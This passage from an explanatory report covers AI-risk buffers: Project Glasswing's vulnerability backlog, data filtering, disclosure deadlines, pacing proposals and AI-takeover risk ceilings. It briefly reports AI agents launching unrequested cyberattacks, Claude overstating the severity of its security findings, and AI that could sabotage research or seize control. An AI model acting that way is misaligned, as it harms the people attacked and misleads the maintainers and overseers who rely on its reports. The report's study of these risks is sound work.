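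*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) groups preparations by when they interrupt the harm. Its running example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can take three kinds of measures, none of which requires controlling the AI model. It can hide employees' contact details to make the attack harder to attempt (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise such emails and let very few people open the most sensitive files (defence). It can also put false documents on its servers so that whatever the criminal steals is less useful (remedy).

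Adaptation follows a three-step cycle. People identify and assess a risk, identify and assess possible responses, and put the best ones into practice while measuring whether they work. The buffer has to be long enough for at least one full cycle.

The last step can take far longer than the first two. Smoking rates took decades to fall after there was clear evidence of harm, even though people knew what to do. Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why responses stall: the people who must carry them out don't know about them, institutions lack the money or skill, or countries fail to coordinate. A buffer of four to eight months leaves little time to fix any of these problems, so much of the work has to begin before the capability appears.

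Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide access to a capability, for example by keeping new models closed for a while. Researchers can give earlier warning by forecasting and testing for capabilities. By the time she wrote, OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that this buffer had begun and that governments should start on measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring.

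She doesn't claim the strategy will always work. Someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. Several dangerous capabilities could also arrive within a few years of each other. She has much less confidence in adaptation as a response to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to that.

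### Making open models harder to retrain

Because bans and patches don't reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model, any lasting safeguard has to be in the weights. Training a finished model to refuse isn't enough, since others can remove the refusals with a little more training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) reports that existing methods for resisting such retraining struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights.

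Researchers tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training text. Their software searched the text for terms on a blocklist and passed suspicious documents to a classifier that selected which ones to remove. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text, and compared them. The filtered models knew much less about topics related to biological weapons, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

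The filtered models remained substantially resistant to relearning the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on text about biological threats. That is more than ten times as much training as models protected by the existing methods withstood.

Like the ratings for safes, this result measures the attacker's effort and needs to be interpreted just as carefully. The test stopped at 10,000 steps, so the models might have resisted for longer. But they originally learned from about 550 billion tokens, roughly 1,800 times as many as the test used, and a well-funded group could probably afford to go well beyond the tested amount. Filtering therefore makes retraining more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

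The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool, so filtering is most useful for information that is also hard to find elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues tested fairly small models, mostly with questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, which don't directly measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon. Filtering may also suit biology better than computer security, because finding software flaws requires ordinary programming knowledge that few developers would remove.

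Filtering does not affect models that are already public. The delay also ends once any developer releases an equally capable model without the filter, so its length depends largely on the least careful developer near the frontier.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic applied the idea of a buffer to computer security. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software. Mozilla, for instance, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

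Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public. According to its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and other developers would soon have equally capable models. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust results it would not publish in detail.

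Anthropic loosened the restrictions in stages. In June it extended access to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In August, four and a half months after the launch, business customers could have a successor, Mythos 5, scan their code and send them its findings, but they could not use the model directly (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026). By October Anthropic had merged Glasswing and another programme for security professionals into three tiers of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

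In the first weeks, Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they considered serious. Outsiders cannot tell how many of these the partners have fixed, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software without announcing it. Much more is public about Anthropic's own search for flaws in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. The table compares figures from May with those that Anthropic (2026) published in November. Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, preserved some of the May figures.

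| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws the models had found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. But the number without one tripled, because Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day while maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog even if nobody reported another flaw. Some of the backlog needs no patch, however. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, and it warns that these may include false alarms.

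*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, gives a bleaker account. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September. A further 4,866 had been reported to maintainers, according to an Infosecurity Magazine article on the review, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the reported flaws.

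KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, compared the two sets of figures. VulnCheck counted only entries marked "fixed", while Anthropic's total of 629 includes any reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch, even if they never replied. Anthropic's total is probably the better measure of repairs. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and ended its review with an advertisement for its own products. Still, at least 87% of the reported flaws had no known patch seven months after the launch.

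Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "duplicate" in the ledger as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck also reported that the number of duplicates had risen from 2 to 1,670 in two months, and took this as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. The rise shows that Anthropic's models often found the same flaw twice, but not how often attackers or other researchers found it too.

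Attackers had exploited two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. VulnCheck sees this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number could also be low because maintainers repaired many flaws before attackers knew about them, which was the purpose of the project.

### Why repairs fell behind

AI made it much faster to find flaws, but people still did most of the work that followed. Security firms hired by Anthropic had to reproduce each suspected flaw, judge how serious it was and write a report. By November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 findings (17%) and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic calls this human review the bottleneck. It also had not yet reported some confirmed flaws because it lacked the capacity.

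Each report then joined a maintainer's queue. In May Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. At that pace, a volunteer who received ten reports and fixed the flaws one at a time would need 20 weeks. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic said the number of patches was also low at that point because most reports were recent and because it had probably missed some repairs that maintainers never announced. The first reason had become less convincing by November.

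Bad reports made the queue longer. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. By early November he had examined 34 and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. In one analysis that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as serious, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Overstated ratings can do damage because maintainers use them to decide what to repair first.

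In October, Anthropic introduced a tool that lets maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything at once. Both approaches avoid the wait for Anthropic to check reports, but they give maintainers more to check.

Companies repaired their own software much faster. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, they patched more than 2,100 flaws with a public Claude model. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to ownership, since a company can change its own code without waiting for a volunteer. Open-source security was therefore limited by how much time people who understand the code could give it. In August Anthropic committed $35 million to open-source security. The Next Web reports that the money takes the form of credits, which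 may help maintainers write and test patches but don't pay for more maintainers.

A patch also protects only the people who install it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release the fix, even if nobody has installed it. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, according to Moody's, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October 2026.

If open-weight models still lag by four to eight months, one as capable as Mythos Preview would have been due between August and December 2026. In early November, nearly 4,500 reported flaws had no known patch. Glasswing gave defenders a head start that many well-staffed companies could use, but open-source maintainers received reports faster than they could act on them.

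### Shorter deadlines for repairs

When researchers report a flaw privately, they usually give the maintainers 90 days before publishing the details. On 16 November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. According to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026), the change applies from 2027, and Anthropic made it because AI makes it more likely that other people will find the same flaw in the meantime.

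Suppose attackers used to take 300 days on average to find a flaw that someone had already reported, with a constant hazard rate. The chance that they found it within 90 days was 1 − exp(−90/300), or 26%. If AI cuts the average to 100 days, that chance rises to 59%. A 30-day deadline would bring the chance of discovery before publication back to 26%.

But the deadline helps only if maintainers meet it. If they don't, publication exposes a flaw that any attacker can still exploit. A shorter deadline may lead a company to assign more staff, but a volunteer with a long queue of reports may have no one to assign. Fewer reports, each with a tested fix, would help that volunteer more.

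### What a government could do in 30 days

The United States has also tried to obtain early access to leading AI models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could use them up to 30 days before their release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this is a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims one. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

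Thirty days is enough time to test a model before release. The AI Security Institute's specialists have defeated some companies' safeguards within hours, so testers could find a weakness, report it and check at least one repair. They could also measure whether the model is much better than earlier ones at hacking or biology, and warn the organisations most at risk.

Thirty days is also enough to repair a few urgent flaws. At two weeks per patch, a maintainer could fix two serious ones, one after the other, and a large company with many engineers could fix hundreds. But Glasswing's results suggest that 30 days is far too short to repair what a thorough scan of the world's software would find. By 22 May, more than six weeks after Glasswing's launch, maintainers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them. Larger projects, such as retraining the staff of power companies or expanding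 the capacity to make vaccines, would barely have started after 30 days.

The month is more useful if officials already have plans to carry out. A government with a list of critical software, contacts at each supplier and engineers on call could begin repairs on the first day, while one without them might spend the whole month getting them in place. Officials also have to share what they learn, since private companies and volunteers maintain most of the software at risk. In November, The Information reported that the US administration was refusing to release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026), so it is hard to know whether officials there are sharing what they learn.

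The benefit of the 30 days of early access depends on whether the developer releases the model's weights. If the model stays closed and open-weight rivals take another four to eight months to catch up, early access gives defenders about 12% to 25% more time to prepare. If the developer releases the weights, the 30 days may be all the time defenders get, and nobody can withdraw the model afterwards.

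## How much time proposals to slow frontier AI would buy

Project Glasswing gave defenders early access to one powerful model but did not slow the development of the next. During 2026, more people in the AI industry came to support slowing development, which they call pacing. Estimates of the delay their proposals would produce range from two or three days to a decade or more.

### From an open letter to a training delay

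In June 2026 Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" that could slow or even pause AI development, loosely modelled on arms control treaties, according to Scientific American. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he didn't think the company really wanted to slow down.

In July the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a much more detailed plan, *AI 2040*. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes co-author Thomas Larsen as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

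The same month, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out what the United States could do alone. Its options were a temporary pause, reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, a limit on which AI models may help with AI research, and a ceiling on risk.

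In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined the calls to slow frontier AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development among democracies, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

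On 30 November Amodei announced the first actual delays. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.) Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. The company would also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making later models more capable. Amodei wanted a law requiring all frontier companies to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days.

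### Where the estimates come from

Most estimates of these delays come from the AI Futures Model, a computer simulation that the AI Futures Project uses for its forecasts. It tracks progress towards three milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
| --- | --- |
| Automated Coder | The leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Matches top human researchers and fully automates AI research |
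| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate nearly all white-collar work |

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) ran Anthropic's measures through the simulation the day after Amodei announced them.

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining one model six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
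| A 14-day wait for every new model | SAR | About 2 weeks |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | TED-AI | About 4 weeks |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | SAR | About 2 months |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | TED-AI | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The simulation first estimates when Automated Coder will arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's favourite method, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), starts from how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from this speed-up, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extrapolate. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, for example, the remainder is 0.5, and three doublings would bring it to 4, making engineers five times as fast. The simulation then follows the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI.

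Each step is uncertain. An older method relied on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length would correspond to Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. The forecasters therefore run the simulation with many sets of assumptions, and Lifland warns that the figures for the 60- to 90-day wait are medians of wide distributions. He also calls it generous to assume that this wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

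The forecasts have also changed quickly. In August the group's most bullish member gave even odds of SAR before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November every member thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They changed their forecasts because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The group published quickly and said the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions.

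### Why six weeks becomes three days

Anthropic delayed pretraining but not the rest of its research. Its staff can keep testing new algorithms and improving existing models, and the January run can use what they learn. It can also use more chips. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, it grows by about 17% in six weeks, and a training run that would have taken 13 weeks would take about 11.

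What the company mainly loses is the new model's help with research. Suppose the new model would make research g times as fast as the current one does, and researchers get it w days late. During those days they do only 1/g of the work they could have done, so the time lost is

L = w × (1 − 1/g)

If research stopped completely without the new model, all 42 days would be lost. If the new model made research 10% faster, the loss would be just under four days. The simulation's loss of two to three days corresponds to a speed-up of about 5% to 8%.

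Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates this delay. The simulation also covers only the pretraining run. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow its progress more than a late training run does.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the simulation is roughly right, though, Anthropic has given up only a few days of its research lead. The commercial cost could still be considerable, because the next model may reach customers later.

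### Waiting before using a new model

A waiting period delays progress more because it applies to every new model. If each model doubles the speed of research, the formula above implies that a 14-day wait delays progress by seven days per model. Over four generations that adds up to 28 days, about the same as the simulation's figure for TED-AI. The delay to SAR is shorter because fewer generations come before it and the early ones speed up research less.

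Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same simulation separately, with superintelligence as the endpoint. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. They attribute the small effect to researchers carrying on with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind. Their figures are close to Lifland's but aren't an independent check, since any flaw in the simulation would affect both.

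In practice the effect could be smaller. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* includes a delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results from it. Some delay exists even without a rule, because companies test a model before relying on it. A 14-day rule would add only four days for a company that already spends ten days on those tests. If only Anthropic waits, a competitor may reach the milestone first.

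Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate, comparing it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland agrees that the period should be longer but calls the commitment "non-negligible", partly because it gives Anthropic practice. A company that has never enforced a 14-day wait would probably struggle to enforce a 90-day one at short notice.

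### Older models or less computing power

The AI Futures Project's own version of a waiting period is much longer. Companies could not use a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. The public would probably get new models before the company's researchers could use them, which would give society some time to respond. The rule would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

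The economist Li Gan has published a model simple enough to estimate what such a rule would do. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes the speed of progress as

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

F is capability, which runs from 0 at Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI. K is the company's computing power, and x is the share it spends on making models more capable. φ(F) is how much the current model helps with research. In Gan's example, K doubles every six months, x is 50%, and φ rises tenfold between the two milestones. The exponent ε is ½, so halving the computing power for research cuts research speed to 71% of what it was. At full speed, the period between the milestones, known as the takeoff, lasts 18 months, a figure Gan took from the AI Futures Project.

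If a nine-month rule is in force from the start, φ depends on the model from nine months earlier, and the takeoff lasts about 25.5 months, a delay of 7.5 months. The same equation gives a delay of 2.6 months for a 60-day wait, less than the AI Futures simulation gives, so the equation may understate the effect of the nine-month rule too. Most of the slowdown comes late, because models nine months apart differ little at first but would differ greatly near the end of a fast takeoff. If AI speeds up research only a little, the rule causes little delay, so people who doubt there will be a fast takeoff have less reason to oppose it.

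Requiring companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for customers slows research in a different way. In the AI Futures Project's example, companies must spend at least 70% of their computing power on running models for outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for capabilities. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% would, for an effective total of 10%. In Gan's equation, cutting x from 50% to 10% initially slows research to 45% of its previous speed, and the takeoff lasts about 28 months instead of 18. It would last about 71 months if the company's computing power stopped growing at the start.

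Customers would benefit from the floor, and companies could keep earning money. But a company might use customers' conversations as training data, or buy AI-generated data from a firm that runs its models. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban both.

By November the group favoured limiting capabilities research itself. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping this research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the period of rapid self-improvement by about a year. Their example company starts at 64%. It would log and classify every job on its chips and publish the totals, which an outside auditor would check. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that waiting periods need the same checks, since a company could otherwise run the forbidden model on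 unmonitored chips.

A compute cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags (2026)*, two members of the group slightly prefer caps but would combine both measures if politics allowed.

Slower growth in the supply of chips might have a larger effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns (2025)* measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete. It assumes better algorithms depend on experiments, which also need chips, and concludes that halving the growth rate of computing power would halve the growth rate of task length. If task length would otherwise double every six months, a milestone four doublings away would arrive in four years instead of two.

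That result leaves out the possibility that AI improves its own algorithms quickly enough to keep accelerating without more chips. Supporters of pacing worry most about this possibility, and restricting chips would delay AI progress less if it happened.

### A ceiling of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project's fourth option limits risk instead of speed. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would combine their estimates and require the company to keep the combined figure below a ceiling, for example 1% a month. A company near the ceiling could slow down, stop using a suspect model, or switch to safer but less efficient methods.

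In the group's example, a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% risk of AI takeover. The ceiling is meant to cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, and the risks are independent, the chance of a takeover within n months is

1 − 0.99³ⁿ

This reaches 40% after 17 months. The table shows how the total keeps growing if every company uses its full allowance.

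| Months | One company | Three companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 11% | 30% |
| 17 | 16% | 40% |
| 30 | 26% | 60% |
| 60 | 45% | 84% |

A slower takeoff therefore needs a lower ceiling. If pacing stretched the takeoff from 18 months to 30, the average would have to fall to about 0.57% per company per month to keep the total at 40%. A ceiling that started at 1% and halved smoothly every year would keep the total below 41% however long the takeoff lasted.

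The risks may not be independent. If all three companies rely on the same safety method, one hidden flaw could cause all three to fail. In the extreme case where they always fail together, the total risk would take 51 months to reach 40%.

The AI Futures Project admits that its ceiling is "enormously high". US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. An aircraft at that limit would have about a 1 in 1.4 million chance of catastrophic failure over a month of continuous flight, roughly 14,000 times lower than 1%.

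Enforcing the ceiling would depend on assessors' judgement, because nobody can measure the risk of an AI takeover by repeated trials. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. By December the AI Futures Project preferred limits on computing power, at least for now.

A company might also need more time to meet a strict risk ceiling than it has before rivals catch up. In the example in Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the most capable model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling without further safety research, so it would have to halve nearly six times. If the company put all its computing power into safety, it could halve the risk every 2.9 months and meet the ceiling in about 17 months. Gan allows 30 months in total, 18 for a full-speed takeoff plus the company's 12-month lead. If safety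 research were half as productive, meeting the ceiling would take 34 months, and the company could not both meet it and stay ahead.

### How much of a lead there is to spend

A company or country can slow down on its own only until a rival catches up. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months.

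A 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay TED-AI by an estimated 3.5 to 5 months, so a company that adopted it alone could lose its lead to its American competitors. A law that applied to all American companies would avoid this problem, but it would not prevent competition from China.

The United States could probably slow down for longer than its lead suggests. Chinese companies learn from American algorithms and train their models on the outputs of American ones, so they would progress more slowly if there were less to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example fitted to that estimate, in which copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Copying contributes less as the gap closes, so a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up. A follower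 with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that computing power is the larger American advantage. The United States has about nine times as much as China, and a leading US company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that the company's advantage could make its research 1.9 times as fast as its rival's at equal capability. The US company could then match its rival's speed with less than a third of its own chips and use the rest for customers and safety. This advantage depends on export controls continuing to limit China's supply.

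Any estimate of the lead also holds only if China doesn't steal the leading models, because copying the weights could let it catch up overnight. Amodei said better protection for the weights was one of the main purposes of the six-week delay. If the delay prevents a theft, it could preserve far more of the lead than it uses up.

The way a company spends its lead matters as well as the lead's length. Gan considers a company that first puts all its computing power into safety, then follows its original development schedule late. Because its computing power quadruples in a year, starting a year late lets it keep the original pace with an eighth of its chips instead of half, leaving the rest for safety work and customers. In Gan's example, one version of this plan has an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services. Gan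 took the 75% from the AI Futures Project's example and did not estimate it independently.

The timing of a slowdown is harder to settle. The AI Futures Project wants most of it late in the takeoff, when the danger is greatest and AI can help most with safety research. But Gan finds that a risk ceiling or a rule requiring older models can increase the danger to the world while reducing the leader's own, because both slow the leader late and let a less careful rival catch up when AI is already very capable. Reserving a minimum amount of computing power for customers spreads the delay more evenly. The better choice depends heavily on whether the rival would slow down too.

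### The dispute over an international agreement

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. He does want talks with China, but he would keep export controls during them, and the law he proposes would not depend on an agreement. Coordination on safety was the third step of his September plan, and in November he welcomed a new hotline for reporting AI incidents. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

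Lifland and the AI Futures Project think that reaching very low risk would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing and try to slow China down in the meantime.

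The two sides mainly disagree about how long it takes to make superintelligent AI safe. If an extra year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, the United States might gain part of that time by acting alone. The waiting period he proposes would provide 3.5 to 5 months, and a 15% cap on capabilities research would provide about a year. China would need roughly a year to catch up with a country that had stopped, so gaining a second year would probably require China to slow down as well. If the work takes a decade, no purely American measure would provide nearly enough time.

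Two treaty proposals aim for delays on that scale. In *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. Inspectors count chips, and companies train models only in audited data centres. Plan S, a treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in November 2025, would require AI chips to be monitored and would hold back advanced AI for much longer, perhaps decades. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter preferred a variant that strictly limits the supply of computing power but lets algorithms improve, and guessed that it would often gain 15 to 30 years. Another feared that researchers would find an algorithm so efficient that limits on large data centres would no longer matter.

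A treaty must also last long enough. Gan's paper on agreements assumes that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country could advance by secretly breaking the deal. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, but after two years it would need less than six. The leader would then have less time to notice and respond, so both sides would have to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, which is still little more than half of the five-year pause in Plan A. Doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

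## How time gained from an AI slowdown would be used

A slowdown makes AI safer only if people use the extra time well. Hong Kong had two years to protect its older people against Covid-19, but about half still hadn't had two vaccine doses when Omicron arrived. Supporters of pacing have suggested many uses for the time.

| Use | How it could lower risk |
| --- | --- |
| Alignment research | Developers learn to build models that behave as intended and to recognise those that don't |
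| Better security | Thieves find it harder to copy a model's weights and run it without safeguards |
| Testing | Developers and governments discover dangerous abilities before many people can use them |
| Legislation | Careless companies have to meet standards that careful ones already accept |
| International agreement | Countries can slow down for longer without falling behind one another |
| Public preparation | Hospitals, software maintainers and others can limit the harm when something goes wrong |

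Some of this work has to start before a slowdown does. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends 23 preparatory measures. They include a data centre designed so that inspectors can verify what its chips are doing, and at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. IFP looked for measures that would be worth having even if automated AI research turns out to be less dangerous than people fear. One supporter of pacing, quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, wants outside auditors to get plenty of practice at overseeing AI companies.

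Better ways of checking what a rival is doing could change whether countries want to race. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, gives an example in a 2026 essay. Suppose a country puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country has good reason to rush too. If the rival is holding back, rushing raises the chance of extinction from 10% to 50%, which few governments would want. Each country may therefore hold back as long as it believes the other will.

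How long a slowdown needs to last depends on its purpose. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that today's researchers are clever enough to align superintelligence, so they would use the time to make people smarter. Carlsmith expects that enhancing biological brains would take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the method, create the people and then wait for them to do the research. Another option is to run detailed copies of human brains on computers, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on this. A delay of a year or two would do little for either plan unless AI greatly sped up the science.

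### Why safety work takes time even if AI does it

Carlsmith's main argument for restraint is that developers have to learn how to make each generation of AI safe before they build it. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so he puts much of his hope in AI systems doing the research. But even if AI systems do nearly all of it, they can still run out of time.

Suppose a safety project needs ten months of thinking and coding, plus two months of training runs and human checks. AI researchers that think 20 times as fast as humans would cut the ten months to two weeks, but the project would still take two and a half months. A company that allowed only one month for it would have to go ahead without the answer. AI would also speed up the work of making models more capable, which would bring the deadline closer.

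Nobody knows how much safety research AI will be able to do. Lifland and the AI Futures Project call AI companies' plans for using AI this way "nebulous". But if safety improves very quickly once advanced AI exists, even a short delay at that point could be valuable. Some researchers also defend close supervision of AI systems not known to be trustworthy as a temporary measure, useful as long as it works and safety work continues.

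Carlsmith would have developers stop at each new level of capability and continue only after showing that the next step meets a safety standard, rather than have researchers solve the whole problem during a single pause. Within one country, a regulator could review a company's confidential evidence and approve the step. This is much harder between rivals. The United States would probably assume that anything it showed an international body would reach China, and leaked secrets could speed up any hidden project there. An agreement that only required developers to stop would avoid this problem, but it would give them no way to resume once they had made their systems safe.

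### How restraint can backfire

Carlsmith's biggest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. A national regulator could restrict AI development without building AI itself, just as an aviation regulator can ground planes without building them, but no neutral body has such authority over countries. A global slowdown might therefore depend on one country with overwhelming military power, or on merging all advanced AI development into a single project, and whoever was in charge could abuse the position.

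A slowdown could also cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian countries. It would leave the world exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that safe superintelligence might help prevent. And a poorly executed one could provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer.

These drawbacks vary with the kind of slowdown. A company that slows down alone gains no power over anyone, though it may lose its lead. A treaty lasting decades would need far more intrusive enforcement. Carlsmith supports "building the brakes" so that governments can slow AI if they get stronger evidence that they need to. He thinks a large coalition could probably hold back the most dangerous systems for a few years, but seriously doubts it could do so for decades. He also disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to give up technical work and concentrate on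 restraint, because technical work could help whether or not a slowdown happens.

### Whether late months are worth more than early ones

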